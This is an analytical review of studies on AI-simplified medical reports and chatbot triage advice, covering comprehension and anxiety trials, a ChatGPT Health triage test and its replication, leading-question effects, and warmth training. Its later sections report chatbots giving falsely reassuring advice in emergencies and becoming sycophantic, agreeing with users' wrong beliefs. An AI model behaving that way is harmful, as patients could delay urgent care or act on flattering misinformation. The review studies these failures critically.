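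There is stronger evidence that empathy can be misplaced than that patients in general find it fake. Only 18 of the 191 caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study rejected empathy altogether. More of the disagreement was about when it was appropriate. Some caregivers welcomed warmth when a topic frightened them, while others wanted a crisp, professional tone when they had to make a quick decision. One did not want a chatbot to sound like "a friend at a kitchen table" in an emergency, because that made the advice harder to trust.

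## Experiments on what readers understand and how anxious they become

Ratings show what people think of a text but not how it affects them, so researchers also give readers a report in its original or simplified form and then measure how much they understood or how worried they feel. Much of this work bears on the common assumption that jargon makes patients anxious because they can't tell how bad the news is, and that plain language should therefore calm them.

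Patients' accounts support the first half of this. In *Disclosing neuroimaging incidental findings*, a study of how people react to brain scan reports, one participant said the jargon left no way to tell "if you have a sinus infection or if you have brain cancer". But jargon can also hide bad news. The people in Gotlieb and colleagues' survey who did not recognise "positive nodes" as bad news would presumably have worried more about a plain version. Simplifying reports could therefore lower anxiety about harmless findings and raise it about serious ones, and the average effect would depend on which reports the researchers chose.

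### The brain MRI trial

Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in a randomised experiment, *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*. They recruited 803 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each person read either a radiologist's report on a man's brain scan or a simplified version that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote when asked, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Everyone then took a quiz on the report, answered three questions about how much it troubled them and took a general test of health literacy.

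| | Original report | Simplified report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 402 | 401 |
| Understanding (0–7) | 5.61 | 5.78 |
| Anxiety (1–5) | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| Health literacy (0–36) | 20.68 | 20.86 |

The simplified report made almost no difference to understanding or anxiety. The gain in understanding was 0.17 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. It was statistically significant on the team's rank-based test (p = 0.007), but not in an ordinary comparison of the two averages (p ≈ 0.09). For anxiety, the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to +0.13 points for the difference, so any calming effect was probably no more than about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

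Alarifi and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, across both groups, people who understood the report better were more anxious (a correlation of 0.18), as were people with higher health literacy (0.28). They call this the "paradox of clarity". They think jargon can protect patients by leaving room for optimism, while patients who read a plain report learn that they have a lesion but not whether it matters.

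That may be true of some patients, but the correlation doesn't show it. The team measured each person only once, so it couldn't see whether anyone's anxiety rose as their understanding improved. With a correlation of 0.18, differences in understanding account for only about 3% of the variation in anxiety. People who score well on a quiz may also differ from those who score badly in many other ways, including how carefully they read the report.

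Careless answering alone could produce the correlation. Participants earned 25 cents for a survey that included a 36-item reading test. More than 80% had a degree, yet 73% scored below the "adequate" level for health literacy, which is hard to explain unless some of them were answering without reading the questions. People who answer at random do badly on quizzes, and their anxiety scores average about 3, the middle of the scale. If attentive readers had anxiety scores a little above 3, understanding and anxiety would rise together even if understanding made nobody more anxious.

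The trial is also a weaker test of the assumption than it looks, because the two groups understood the report about equally well. Readers of the original already got 80% of the quiz right, so there was little confusion for the simplified version to remove. If the correlation were entirely causal, a gain of an eighth of a standard deviation in understanding would raise anxiety by about 0.02 points, far too little for a trial of this size to detect. The trial could not have detected an equally strong calming effect either.

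The readers also had little at stake, since the report described a stranger's brain. Three-quarters of them were men, 97% were white and most were in their thirties, so they were not typical of patients waiting for scan results. One of the three anxiety questions came from a scale that measures how much people dwell on pain, which a scan report might not affect much.

The choice of prompt may matter too. The team asked ChatGPT and Gemini to rank eight questions patients might ask about a report, and chose the one both ranked first. One of the others was "Is there anything I should be worried about in this radiology report?" An anxious patient might well ask that instead, and the answer would probably affect their anxiety more than a plain-language paraphrase would.

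Alarifi and colleagues recommend adding context from a clinician, who can tell a patient, "You don't need to worry about that." As in consultations, explaining why a finding is harmless would probably reassure the patient more than that sentence alone. A model could draft the explanation for a clinician to check.

### Patients who read both versions

A study of heart patients had a much more dramatic result. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a heart hospital in Xiamen, China, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write plain-language reports for 100 people having a repeat echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Half had chronic heart failure and half had had a heart attack. A clinician checked every report before the patient saw it.

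On a six-question anxiety scale that runs from 6 to 24, the patients averaged 8.38 after the scan, 20.14 after receiving the conventional report and 12.78 after reading the plain one. The study also included 85 relatives, who rated the plain reports for anxiety relief about as highly as the patients did (4.59 and 4.56 out of 5).

Everyone read the conventional report first, so the plain report always came when anxiety was highest. Some of the 7.4-point fall in anxiety that followed would probably have happened anyway as the shock wore off. Patients were also answering the same questions for the third time, just after reading something meant to help them, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. No group answered again before getting the plain report, so nobody can tell how much of the fall that report caused. The researchers accept this and call the fall an upper bound on the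 true effect.

They say they could not run a parallel control group because withholding the conventional report would have been unethical. But they could have given every patient the conventional report and randomly assigned each to get the plain version either straight away or after the last questionnaire. That would have made the comparison fair while still giving every patient both reports.

The anxiety scores are also unusually uniform. Inpatients' scores rose by an average of 137.7% after the conventional report, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. The scale uses whole numbers, and a rise from 8 to 19 is 137.5%, while a rise from 8 to 20 is 150%. Nearly all the inpatients must therefore have had the same score before the report and the same score after it. The overall averages and spreads are exactly what would result if 62 patients had gone from 8 to 19 and 38 had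 gone from 9 to 22. People with serious heart disease rarely react so similarly, and someone should check the raw data before relying on these figures.

The rise is surprising because in an older study, *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants*, people who received their own conventional MRI reports averaged only 15.2 out of 100 for anxiety. Investigators and ethics board members had predicted much higher scores. Research volunteers have less reason to expect bad news than heart patients do, but the result suggests that professionals can overestimate how much a technical report frightens people.

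If the plain heart reports did calm patients, the added content may have mattered more than the simpler words. Each report compared the new scan with the previous one, explained the main abnormalities and answered questions the patient was likely to have. Someone with heart failure probably wants to know above all whether their heart is getting better or worse, which they can't learn from a plain paraphrase of a single scan. But the extra content can also introduce new errors. In one of 60 reports that the team tested beforehand, the model wrongly inferred that a patient needed a pacemaker.

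A larger study from the University of California, San Francisco used the same reading order. According to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, 1,815 online volunteers imagined they were patients and read three lung cancer screening reports, each followed by a ChatGPT version that a radiologist had checked. After reading the simplified versions, the volunteers reported better understanding and less anxiety. They were also more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling their doctor the same day.

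Whether that willingness to wait is good depends on what the scan found. One of the reports was negative for cancer, one was mixed and one was highly suspicious. Less anxiety and fewer phone calls are welcome after a negative scan, but a reader who becomes calmer and decides to wait after a highly suspicious one may have been falsely reassured, even if every word was accurate. Results averaged over all three reports don't separate these cases.

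Nobody has yet shown that simplification by itself lowers anxiety. The best-designed comparison found no effect, but its simplified text hardly changed what readers understood. The studies that found a drop in anxiety could not separate the effect of simplification from the effect of reading order. A better experiment would randomly assign patients to one version of their own report and check whether their worry falls when the finding is harmless and remains when it is serious.

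### Larger gains in understanding

Simplification can improve understanding much more than it did in the brain MRI trial. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, recruited 576 people without medical training at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany. Each person read one of five German documents and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. The survey software randomly assigned each person either the doctor's original or a version that ChatGPT had simplified in late 2024.

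| Document | Original (% correct) | Simplified (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical report | 75.2 | 92.9 |
| Discharge summary | 61.8 | 88.7 |
| CT report | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| MRI report | 53.7 | 80.3 |
| Pathology report | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Average | 62.2 | 82.2 |

Readers of the simplified texts did about as well as readers of the simplified brain MRI report, who got 83% of their quiz right, but the Mainz readers had much more trouble with the original texts than the MRI readers had with theirs. This suggests that the brain MRI trial found so little because its quiz was too easy, its readers already knew such language, or both. Unfortunately, the Mainz study did not measure anxiety. With a 20-point gain in understanding, it would have been a far better test of whether confusion causes fear.

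Nearly a quarter of the participants did not finish the quiz. Dropout was slightly higher among readers of the originals, and if the most confused people gave up, the true gap could be larger. The team also treated each answer as independent, although each person gave several, so the results for individual documents are less certain than the published p-values imply. Most of the gaps are large enough that this probably doesn't matter. ChatGPT simplified each document ten times, and the team chose one version they had confirmed was complete. A patient using a chatbot at home would get whatever it produced first.

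Pathology reports, which describe tissue examined under a microscope, showed the smallest gain, and it was not statistically significant. Stephan and colleagues suggest that the abstract classifications in these reports are hard to express in everyday language. A reader can learn that a tumour is "grade 2" without knowing what that means for treatment or survival.

An earlier study of pathology reports found a bigger improvement. In Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing doctor-patient communication using large language models for pathology report interpretation*, patients scored 7.98 out of 10 for comprehension with reports simplified by GPT-4, compared with 5.23 with the originals. Richter and colleagues, who included this study in their review, report that consultation time fell by 70%. Their review found no randomised trials, so this result is weaker evidence than the smaller improvement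 in Mainz. Consultations could have been shorter because patients arrived better informed, or because the simplified reports made things sound settled and patients had fewer questions.

Patients' approval is weak evidence that a pathology summary conveys the right level of risk. Koulong Leussa (2025) showed a ChatGPT summary of a colonoscopy report to 208 patients and 33 pathologists. Of the patients, 83% found it helpful, but the pathologists noticed omissions and thought its risk scores were too high. A patient could easily understand an inflated score and worry more than the tissue sample justified.

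### Cancer patients and their CT reports

Most of these readers were not reading about their own health. An exception is *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), in which 200 adults with cancer in Munich received reports on routine CT scans that checked whether their disease had changed. Half got the standard report, and half got a version that Meta's Llama 3.3 had simplified and a radiologist had to review.

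The simplified reports cut the median reading time from seven minutes to two and lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 13.7 to 8.9. Patients who received them reported much less mental effort, and their odds of giving a higher comprehension rating were about 13 times as great. These ratings show how well patients thought they understood the reports, as the main outcomes did not include a comprehension test.

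The trial assigned patients alternately, so staff could have predicted which version the next person would get. The groups could then have differed from the start, for instance if staff waited for a more suitable patient before handing out a certain version. The patients also knew which kind of report they had. These problems could have inflated the ratings, but they are unlikely to explain a five-minute difference in reading time.

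Radiologists who reviewed the simplified reports found factual errors in 6% and omissions in 7%, with severe problems accounting for 4% in each case. The trial's published outcomes do not include anxiety, so they do not show whether a clear account of a growing cancer distressed people more than a technical one.

### Changes of meaning that two radiologists missed

People can react differently to a text when they know a chatbot wrote it. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) avoided this by concealing the use of AI. They randomly gave 100 adults in a German radiology waiting area either a conventional brain MRI report or a version that GPT-4o had simplified. The fictitious report described a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) and several incidental findings.

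On five-point scales, readers rated the simplified report 4.00 for clarity and structure and 4.03 for tone and trust, compared with 2.17 and 2.83 for the original. They took no comprehension test. The comparison was also bound to favour the simplified report, because it was written for patients and the original was in the language doctors use with each other.

Two experienced radiologists had approved the simplified report before readers saw it, but Horr and colleagues later identified three changes of meaning in it. It attributed the patient's headache to the tumour, called the brain's blood supply normal and described thickened sinus lining as mild chronic inflammation, none of which the original report had established.

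The changes could affect patients. Someone told that a tumour is causing their headaches may be more eager to have it removed, and more disappointed if the headaches continue. Being told that the blood supply is normal sounds comforting, but the same report mentioned an old infarction, an area of brain tissue that had died from lack of blood. The readers had no way to detect these changes, and the clear explanations may have made them trust the report more. Even a reviewer who has the original report can easily miss that a plausible explanation was not in it.

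Readers' preference for plain language doesn't seem to depend much on how bad the news is. In Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 314 patients compared radiologists' reports with 50-word ChatGPT versions without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's version in 65% of comparisons when the scan was normal and 62% when it was highly suggestive of cancer. The scans were other people's, so patients may respond differently to a report about their own possible cancer.

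### Patients' reactions to simplified clinical notes

A clinical note is the record a doctor makes after an appointment, and many American patients can now read theirs online. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes*, Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to add five kinds of help to notes about breast cancer: a simplified version, definitions, common questions with answers, key information and a to-do list. They asked 200 online volunteers, nearly all women over 40, to read three notes each. One note came with no help, one with the simplified version and definitions, and one with all five kinds of help.

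With all five, the average score on questions about what the patient should do next rose from 54% to 61%. The gain was clearer for real notes (45% to 54%) than for notes a clinician had written for the study, which were already easier. Scores were slightly higher with the simplified version and definitions alone than with the full set, perhaps because the extra material gave readers more to misunderstand.

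Readers' self-rated comprehension rose much more than their test scores. It went from 1.45 to 2.25 on a scale that the paper describes as running from 0 to 3, although the questionnaire shows five options. Either way, it rose by at least a fifth of the scale, while test scores rose by only seven percentage points. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people whether they understood. One patient the team interviewed predicted that simplification would make people think they understood more than they did.

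The interviews were with seven women who had had breast cancer, most of whom read GPT-4's versions of their own notes. One was scared by the word "invasive" in her original note, which fits the idea that jargon causes fear. Another said that before she had such a tool, she would search websites that probably didn't apply to her cancer and "literally sit at my desktop and cry". For her, the realistic alternative to GPT-4's explanation was a worse one from the internet.

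Not every patient liked the simplified text. One felt it was "kind of talking down to you" and compared it to third-grade writing, well below the recommended sixth-grade level. Another found it a little too casual for the subject but much easier to understand. Simple text need not be childish, but a model that aims only for short words and sentences may make it so.

The patient who found the tone too casual also called the tool "less stressful to read" because it was less overwhelming, but said that some of its information made her more worried because it raised things she "hadn't conceived of yet". A clearer explanation can relieve one fear and create another in the same reader, and an average anxiety score would not show these separate effects.

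She also described the shock of her diagnosis as a betrayal, saying, "My body had turned traitor." The metaphor was her own, not GPT-4's. Such images are personal, and this one may capture a patient's distress exactly, but a clinic or chatbot that told her that her body had betrayed her might add to that distress, as talk of a "battle" can.

Clinicians who checked GPT-4's additions found 82 errors and considered 28 of them misleading and potentially harmful. One correction was purely about wording. GPT-4 had defined an uncertain genetic result as one that "may or may not contribute to cancer development". To reduce worry, the clinicians wanted it to explain that doctors don't yet have enough information to know. Their version explains better why the result is uncertain, but nobody tested whether patients find it less frightening.

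### HELP-Med and facts that don't get across

All these people read a finished text, but someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms has to decide what to mention and then work out which parts of the answers matter. The HELP-Med trial by Bean and colleagues, the source of the twelve conversations in the Heidelberg study, tested how well people manage this. It randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a search engine. They read invented medical scenarios and then said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

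The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could name a relevant condition almost every time, but most of their users did not name one.

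Some users described only part of the scenario, so the model had less information than when it was given the full text. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user left it out of their answer. Models often suggested several possibilities, and users with no medical training had little basis for choosing between them. A reviewer who checked only whether the right condition appeared in the conversation would have counted many of these conversations as successes.

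The trial did not vary the wording of the answers, so it can't show how much of the loss came from jargon, long lists or poor explanations rather than from what users left out. It does show why a correct answer is not enough. Listing gallstones in the middle of five causes is accurate, but it helps less than explaining that pain after fatty meals makes gallstones the most likely cause.

When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the results did not predict how well real people would do. Models playing patients tend to describe their symptoms clearly and follow the answers, which many people found difficult. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could miss most of these failures.

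The participants were acting out scenarios. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The three models are now old, and a current chatbot may ask better questions before suggesting a cause. More medical knowledge alone would have done little to help these users name a condition, since the models already identified the condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. But they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so some users who followed the advice perfectly would still have gone to the wrong place.

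## Controlled tests of false reassurance and needless alarm in advice about urgency

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom often want to know how soon they need care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than clinicians judge necessary, and over-triage means advising more. Under-triage is a dangerous form of false reassurance because the patient may wait too long. Over-triage can cause needless fear and a wasted trip to hospital.

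Researchers usually study these errors with vignettes, which are short written cases. They ask clinicians to agree on how urgent a case is, then compare a model's advice with the clinicians' answer. They can also change one detail, such as the patient's sex or a remark from a relative, and ask the model again. If the advice consistently changes while the symptoms stay the same, the new detail is the likely cause. Such comparisons are rarely possible with real patients, who differ from one another in many ways at once.

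### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes from 30 cases. Each case had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to place each vignette on a four-level urgency scale. They settled on one level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

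The team gave ChatGPT Health each vignette in 16 variants, for 960 responses in total. The variants covered every combination of four details: the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of transport made it hard to get care. The team asked the model for a short explanation, a letter for one of four levels of urgency and a confidence score, and told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

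These are the results for the 480 responses where only one level was right.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct (%) | Under-triage (%) | Over-triage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2 | – | 64.8 |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 21.9 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4 | 51.6 | – |

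ChatGPT Health was most accurate for cases of intermediate urgency. It understated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overstated it for 65% of cases that needed no doctor.

Much of the over-triage was mild, such as advice to book an appointment when the patient only needed to rest at home (Healthcare Brew, 2026). One of these cases was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and suggesting a doctor's visit for that seems forgivable. But the table shows 35 responses in which ChatGPT Health sent patients to the emergency room when they could have waited a day or two. This contradicts Healthcare Brew's report that the tool sent nobody there without an emergency.

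Test results made false alarms much rarer. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the stay-at-home cases without test results and 34% with them. It under-triaged emergencies slightly more often with test results (56% against 47%), perhaps because some normal values made the patient look safe, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The figure of 52% rests on only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. All 33 of these responses still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. When a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right, which lowered the under-triage rate across the six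 emergencies to 17%. However, the team ran the later tests about two weeks after the first, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, said that the tool got textbook emergencies right but struggled when there was an "element of time". This describes the results better than the headline figure does. Asthma attacks and ketoacidosis can look manageable for hours before they become deadly.

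The team also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. In one case about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although blood tests don't measure suicide risk. The team calls the pattern "inverted" because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Across all seven suicide cases, however, it appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had identified a method and 20% when they had not. "Inconsistent" is a better description, though it is still a serious fault for a crisis warning to appear unpredictably.

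### How an explanation can reassure against its own facts

In the asthma case, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler have only partly helped. Their blood oxygen is low, they can blow out air at only about 62% of their best speed, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly high. The carbon dioxide is especially worrying because fast breathing during an asthma attack usually lowers it, so a high level suggests that the patient is tiring. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these findings together as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail.

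ChatGPT Health's explanation described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well". It then added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In 13 of the 16 variants with these test results, the advice was to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

Each of these statements is true, but they don't support the conclusion. The explanation includes an early sign of danger, which is then discounted because a later sign is missing. Being unable to finish a sentence is a sign of a severe attack, but a patient who can still speak may already be in danger, so being able to speak is poor evidence that they will be safe overnight.

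The order of the facts also makes the advice more reassuring. In an invented example, "Your carbon dioxide is high, but you can still speak in full sentences" leaves the reader with the good news. "You can still speak in full sentences, but your carbon dioxide is high, so go to the emergency department now" gives the same facts in reverse order and adds an instruction, which leaves the reader with a sense of urgency.

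The diabetes answers followed a similar pattern. One suggested early or mild ketoacidosis and then noted that the patient was keeping sips of fluid down. Another read, "Your vital signs and ability to sip fluids are reassuring" before warning that things could get worse.

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would not have helped a patient spot its errors. It averaged 79% when the advice was right and 76% when it was wrong, and within the same case it did not predict which answers were right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 psychiatric emergencies and expressed high confidence each time.

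### What the odds ratio of 11.7 means

Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that in borderline cases, where the doctors had accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health was more likely to change its advice when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). The advice differed from that given for the basic version of the case in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a remark and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one, so a change was four times as likely.

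Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. Here they were 8 to 232 without the remark and 32 to 208 with it, so they were about 4.5 times as high with the remark. The published ratio is larger because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within a single case. If some cases change easily and others hardly ever do, that effect is larger than the pooled counts suggest. The published estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

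Of the 40 changes, counting those with and without the remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline cases fell below the lowest level the doctors accepted. In clear cases that needed care within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance. These results do not show that patients were 11.7 times as likely to get dangerous advice.

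The remark therefore made ChatGPT Health's advice less stable in borderline cases, but these figures don't show that it made the advice consistently more relaxed. The study found no clear effect of race, sex or obstacles to care, although it recorded too few errors to rule one out.

### OpenAI's reply and a replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were clearer and more complete than most patients' messages, so the tool would be unlikely to do better in real use. Neither side tested whether real conversations would be safer, but participants in the HELP-Med trial often left out details or misread the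 answers, which is some reason to doubt it.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much question format mattered. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they gave the 60 basic vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a version phrased as a patient might write it, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then converted the written answers into letters.

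| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes (%) | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Written answer | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's style | Written answer | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4 | 20.8 |

Written answers to these emergencies looked less safe than forced-letter answers, though they should have looked safer if the forced letter had caused most of the errors. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the answers to the patient-style messages, they found that many of those scored as misses told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the automated judges scored "today" as "within 24–48 hours".

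Many answers also depended on something the patient could check. The models typically told the person with diabetes that it looked like ketoacidosis and that they should test their glucose and ketones immediately, then go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't test. That is good safety-netting, and a doctor who reviewed a sample considered such an answer safe, but it counted as a failure when reduced to a single letter.

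An earlier experiment by the same team suggested the opposite. On an asthma case that language models had written under a doctor's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. The team concluded that natural conversation "rescues" a model's advice, but they have now withdrawn that claim. They also accept that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

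The strongest objection is the one about sample size. Two illnesses are too few to establish a general rate for emergencies. One of the study's peer reviewers also pointed out that 16 variants of a vignette add little information if the variations hardly affect the answer.

The objection to the doctors' labels is partly right. The doctor who reviewed the replication did not agree that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department. The diabetes label is also debatable, because the patient's blood pH was 7.31, just above the usual cut-off of 7.30 for ketoacidosis. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the patient's results as a whole still met the criteria.

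The artificial format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt and the asthma patient's test results, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 attempts at the basic version, which ChatGPT Health got wrong. According to the study log, ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain the difference. Without the test results, the other models usually chose the less urgent option too.

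Researchers do not yet know what would happen if the model could ask questions and get replies. In the replication, 37% of the written answers to patient-style messages included a question for the patient, but the test ended without a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest preparing the patient's replies in advance so that researchers can judge the advice at the end of a conversation.

### Fewer missed emergencies or fewer false alarms

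A chatbot that told everyone to go to hospital would miss no emergencies. Unless it gets better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, a chatbot can miss fewer emergencies only by raising more false alarms.

In this invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain, and 50 of them have an emergency. The chatbot estimates how likely each person is to be in danger and sends those above a cut-off to hospital. The first three rows show the same model with different cut-offs, and the last row shows a model that is better at telling emergencies from other cases.

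| When the chatbot sends people to hospital | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if danger is very likely | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| If danger is fairly likely | 42 | 8 | 151 |
| Unless danger is very unlikely | 49 | 1 | 475 |
| Better model, middle cut-off | 47 | 3 | 63 |

Moving from the first row to the third catches 24 more emergencies and frightens 453 more people who are fine. That may be worth it, since a missed heart attack is usually far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. But false alarms fill emergency departments, and people who get too many may stop believing the warnings. An instruction to "avoid alarming patients" could push a model towards the first row, and one to "always be cautious" could push it towards the third, but neither makes the model better at recognising emergencies.

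A low rate of missed emergencies is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, make this point about their own 50 vignettes. Half were emergencies, so sending everyone to hospital would miss none of them but still be wrong in half the cases.

The six models they tested in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than that rule. The models recognised 93% to 100% of emergencies and sent at most 4% of the other cases to the emergency department, even though patients or relatives played down the symptoms in some vignettes. They had more trouble deciding whether someone needed a clinic appointment or could stay at home. The best model got 88% of the stay-at-home cases right and the worst got 52%. Many urological emergencies, such as a twisted testicle,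 have distinctive symptoms, so these results don't show whether newer models still miss slow-building emergencies like the asthma attack.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which three chatbots answered 150 breathing-related questions in their own words. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the questions and over-triaged 5.3%, compared with 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of both errors, so it seems to have been better at telling urgent cases from less urgent ones, not just more cautious.

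ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. False reassurance despite warning signs was among the most frequent major safety errors. Where safety-netting (advice on when to seek further care) mattered, ChatGPT-5.5 gave complete instructions for 88% of questions and Grok 4.1 for 70%. Chatbots did worse on depression in older people. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, under-triage ranged from 10% to 22% and over-triage from 8% to 11%.

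A better model or better information about the patient can reduce both errors. For example, if a chatbot asks someone with diabetes to measure their ketones, the result helps separate those who need an ambulance from those who don't. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions matters for this reason, although the company hasn't shown that the questions work.

### Leading questions

Patients often ask about treatment in a way that suggests the answer they expect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this wording affects what a model concludes from medical research. The team gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Since the evidence was the same, both answers should have reached the same conclusion. The team used 6,614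 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged what each answer concluded.

Answers to questions framed in opposite ways agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for answers to the same positive question asked twice. The framing therefore accounted for about four percentage points of disagreement. Most of the disagreement came from the models' ordinary variation or mistakes by the judge.

The effect was larger in conversations where the user kept pushing. The user first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials. The user then asked a leading question such as "This means I should get X, that's safe right?", and finally thanked the model for its advice and announced a decision. Agreement was 70.7% for opposite framings and 78.4% for repeated positive ones, a gap of nearly eight points, compared with three points for single questions.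 Using technical rather than plain wording made no clear difference, although the team compared them on only two simple types of question.

These figures measure consistency, so they don't show which of two conflicting answers was wrong. A hopeful question could prompt false reassurance about a useless treatment, or a sceptical one could make a good treatment look worthless. The study also did not test advice about urgency. A patient who writes "It's just indigestion, right?" might get a more comforting answer than one who asks whether it could be a heart attack, but researchers would need to test that separately.

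### Training models to be warmer

Training a model to be kind may also make it more likely to agree with a patient. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' answers from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

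In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on questions from medical exams and by 7.4 across all four sets. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average on questions with nothing added.) In one example, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

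The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Many patients do both, for example by writing that they are scared and sure they have only pulled a muscle.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the gap. Most of the warm models kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they seem to have kept their abilities but become less likely to contradict the user.

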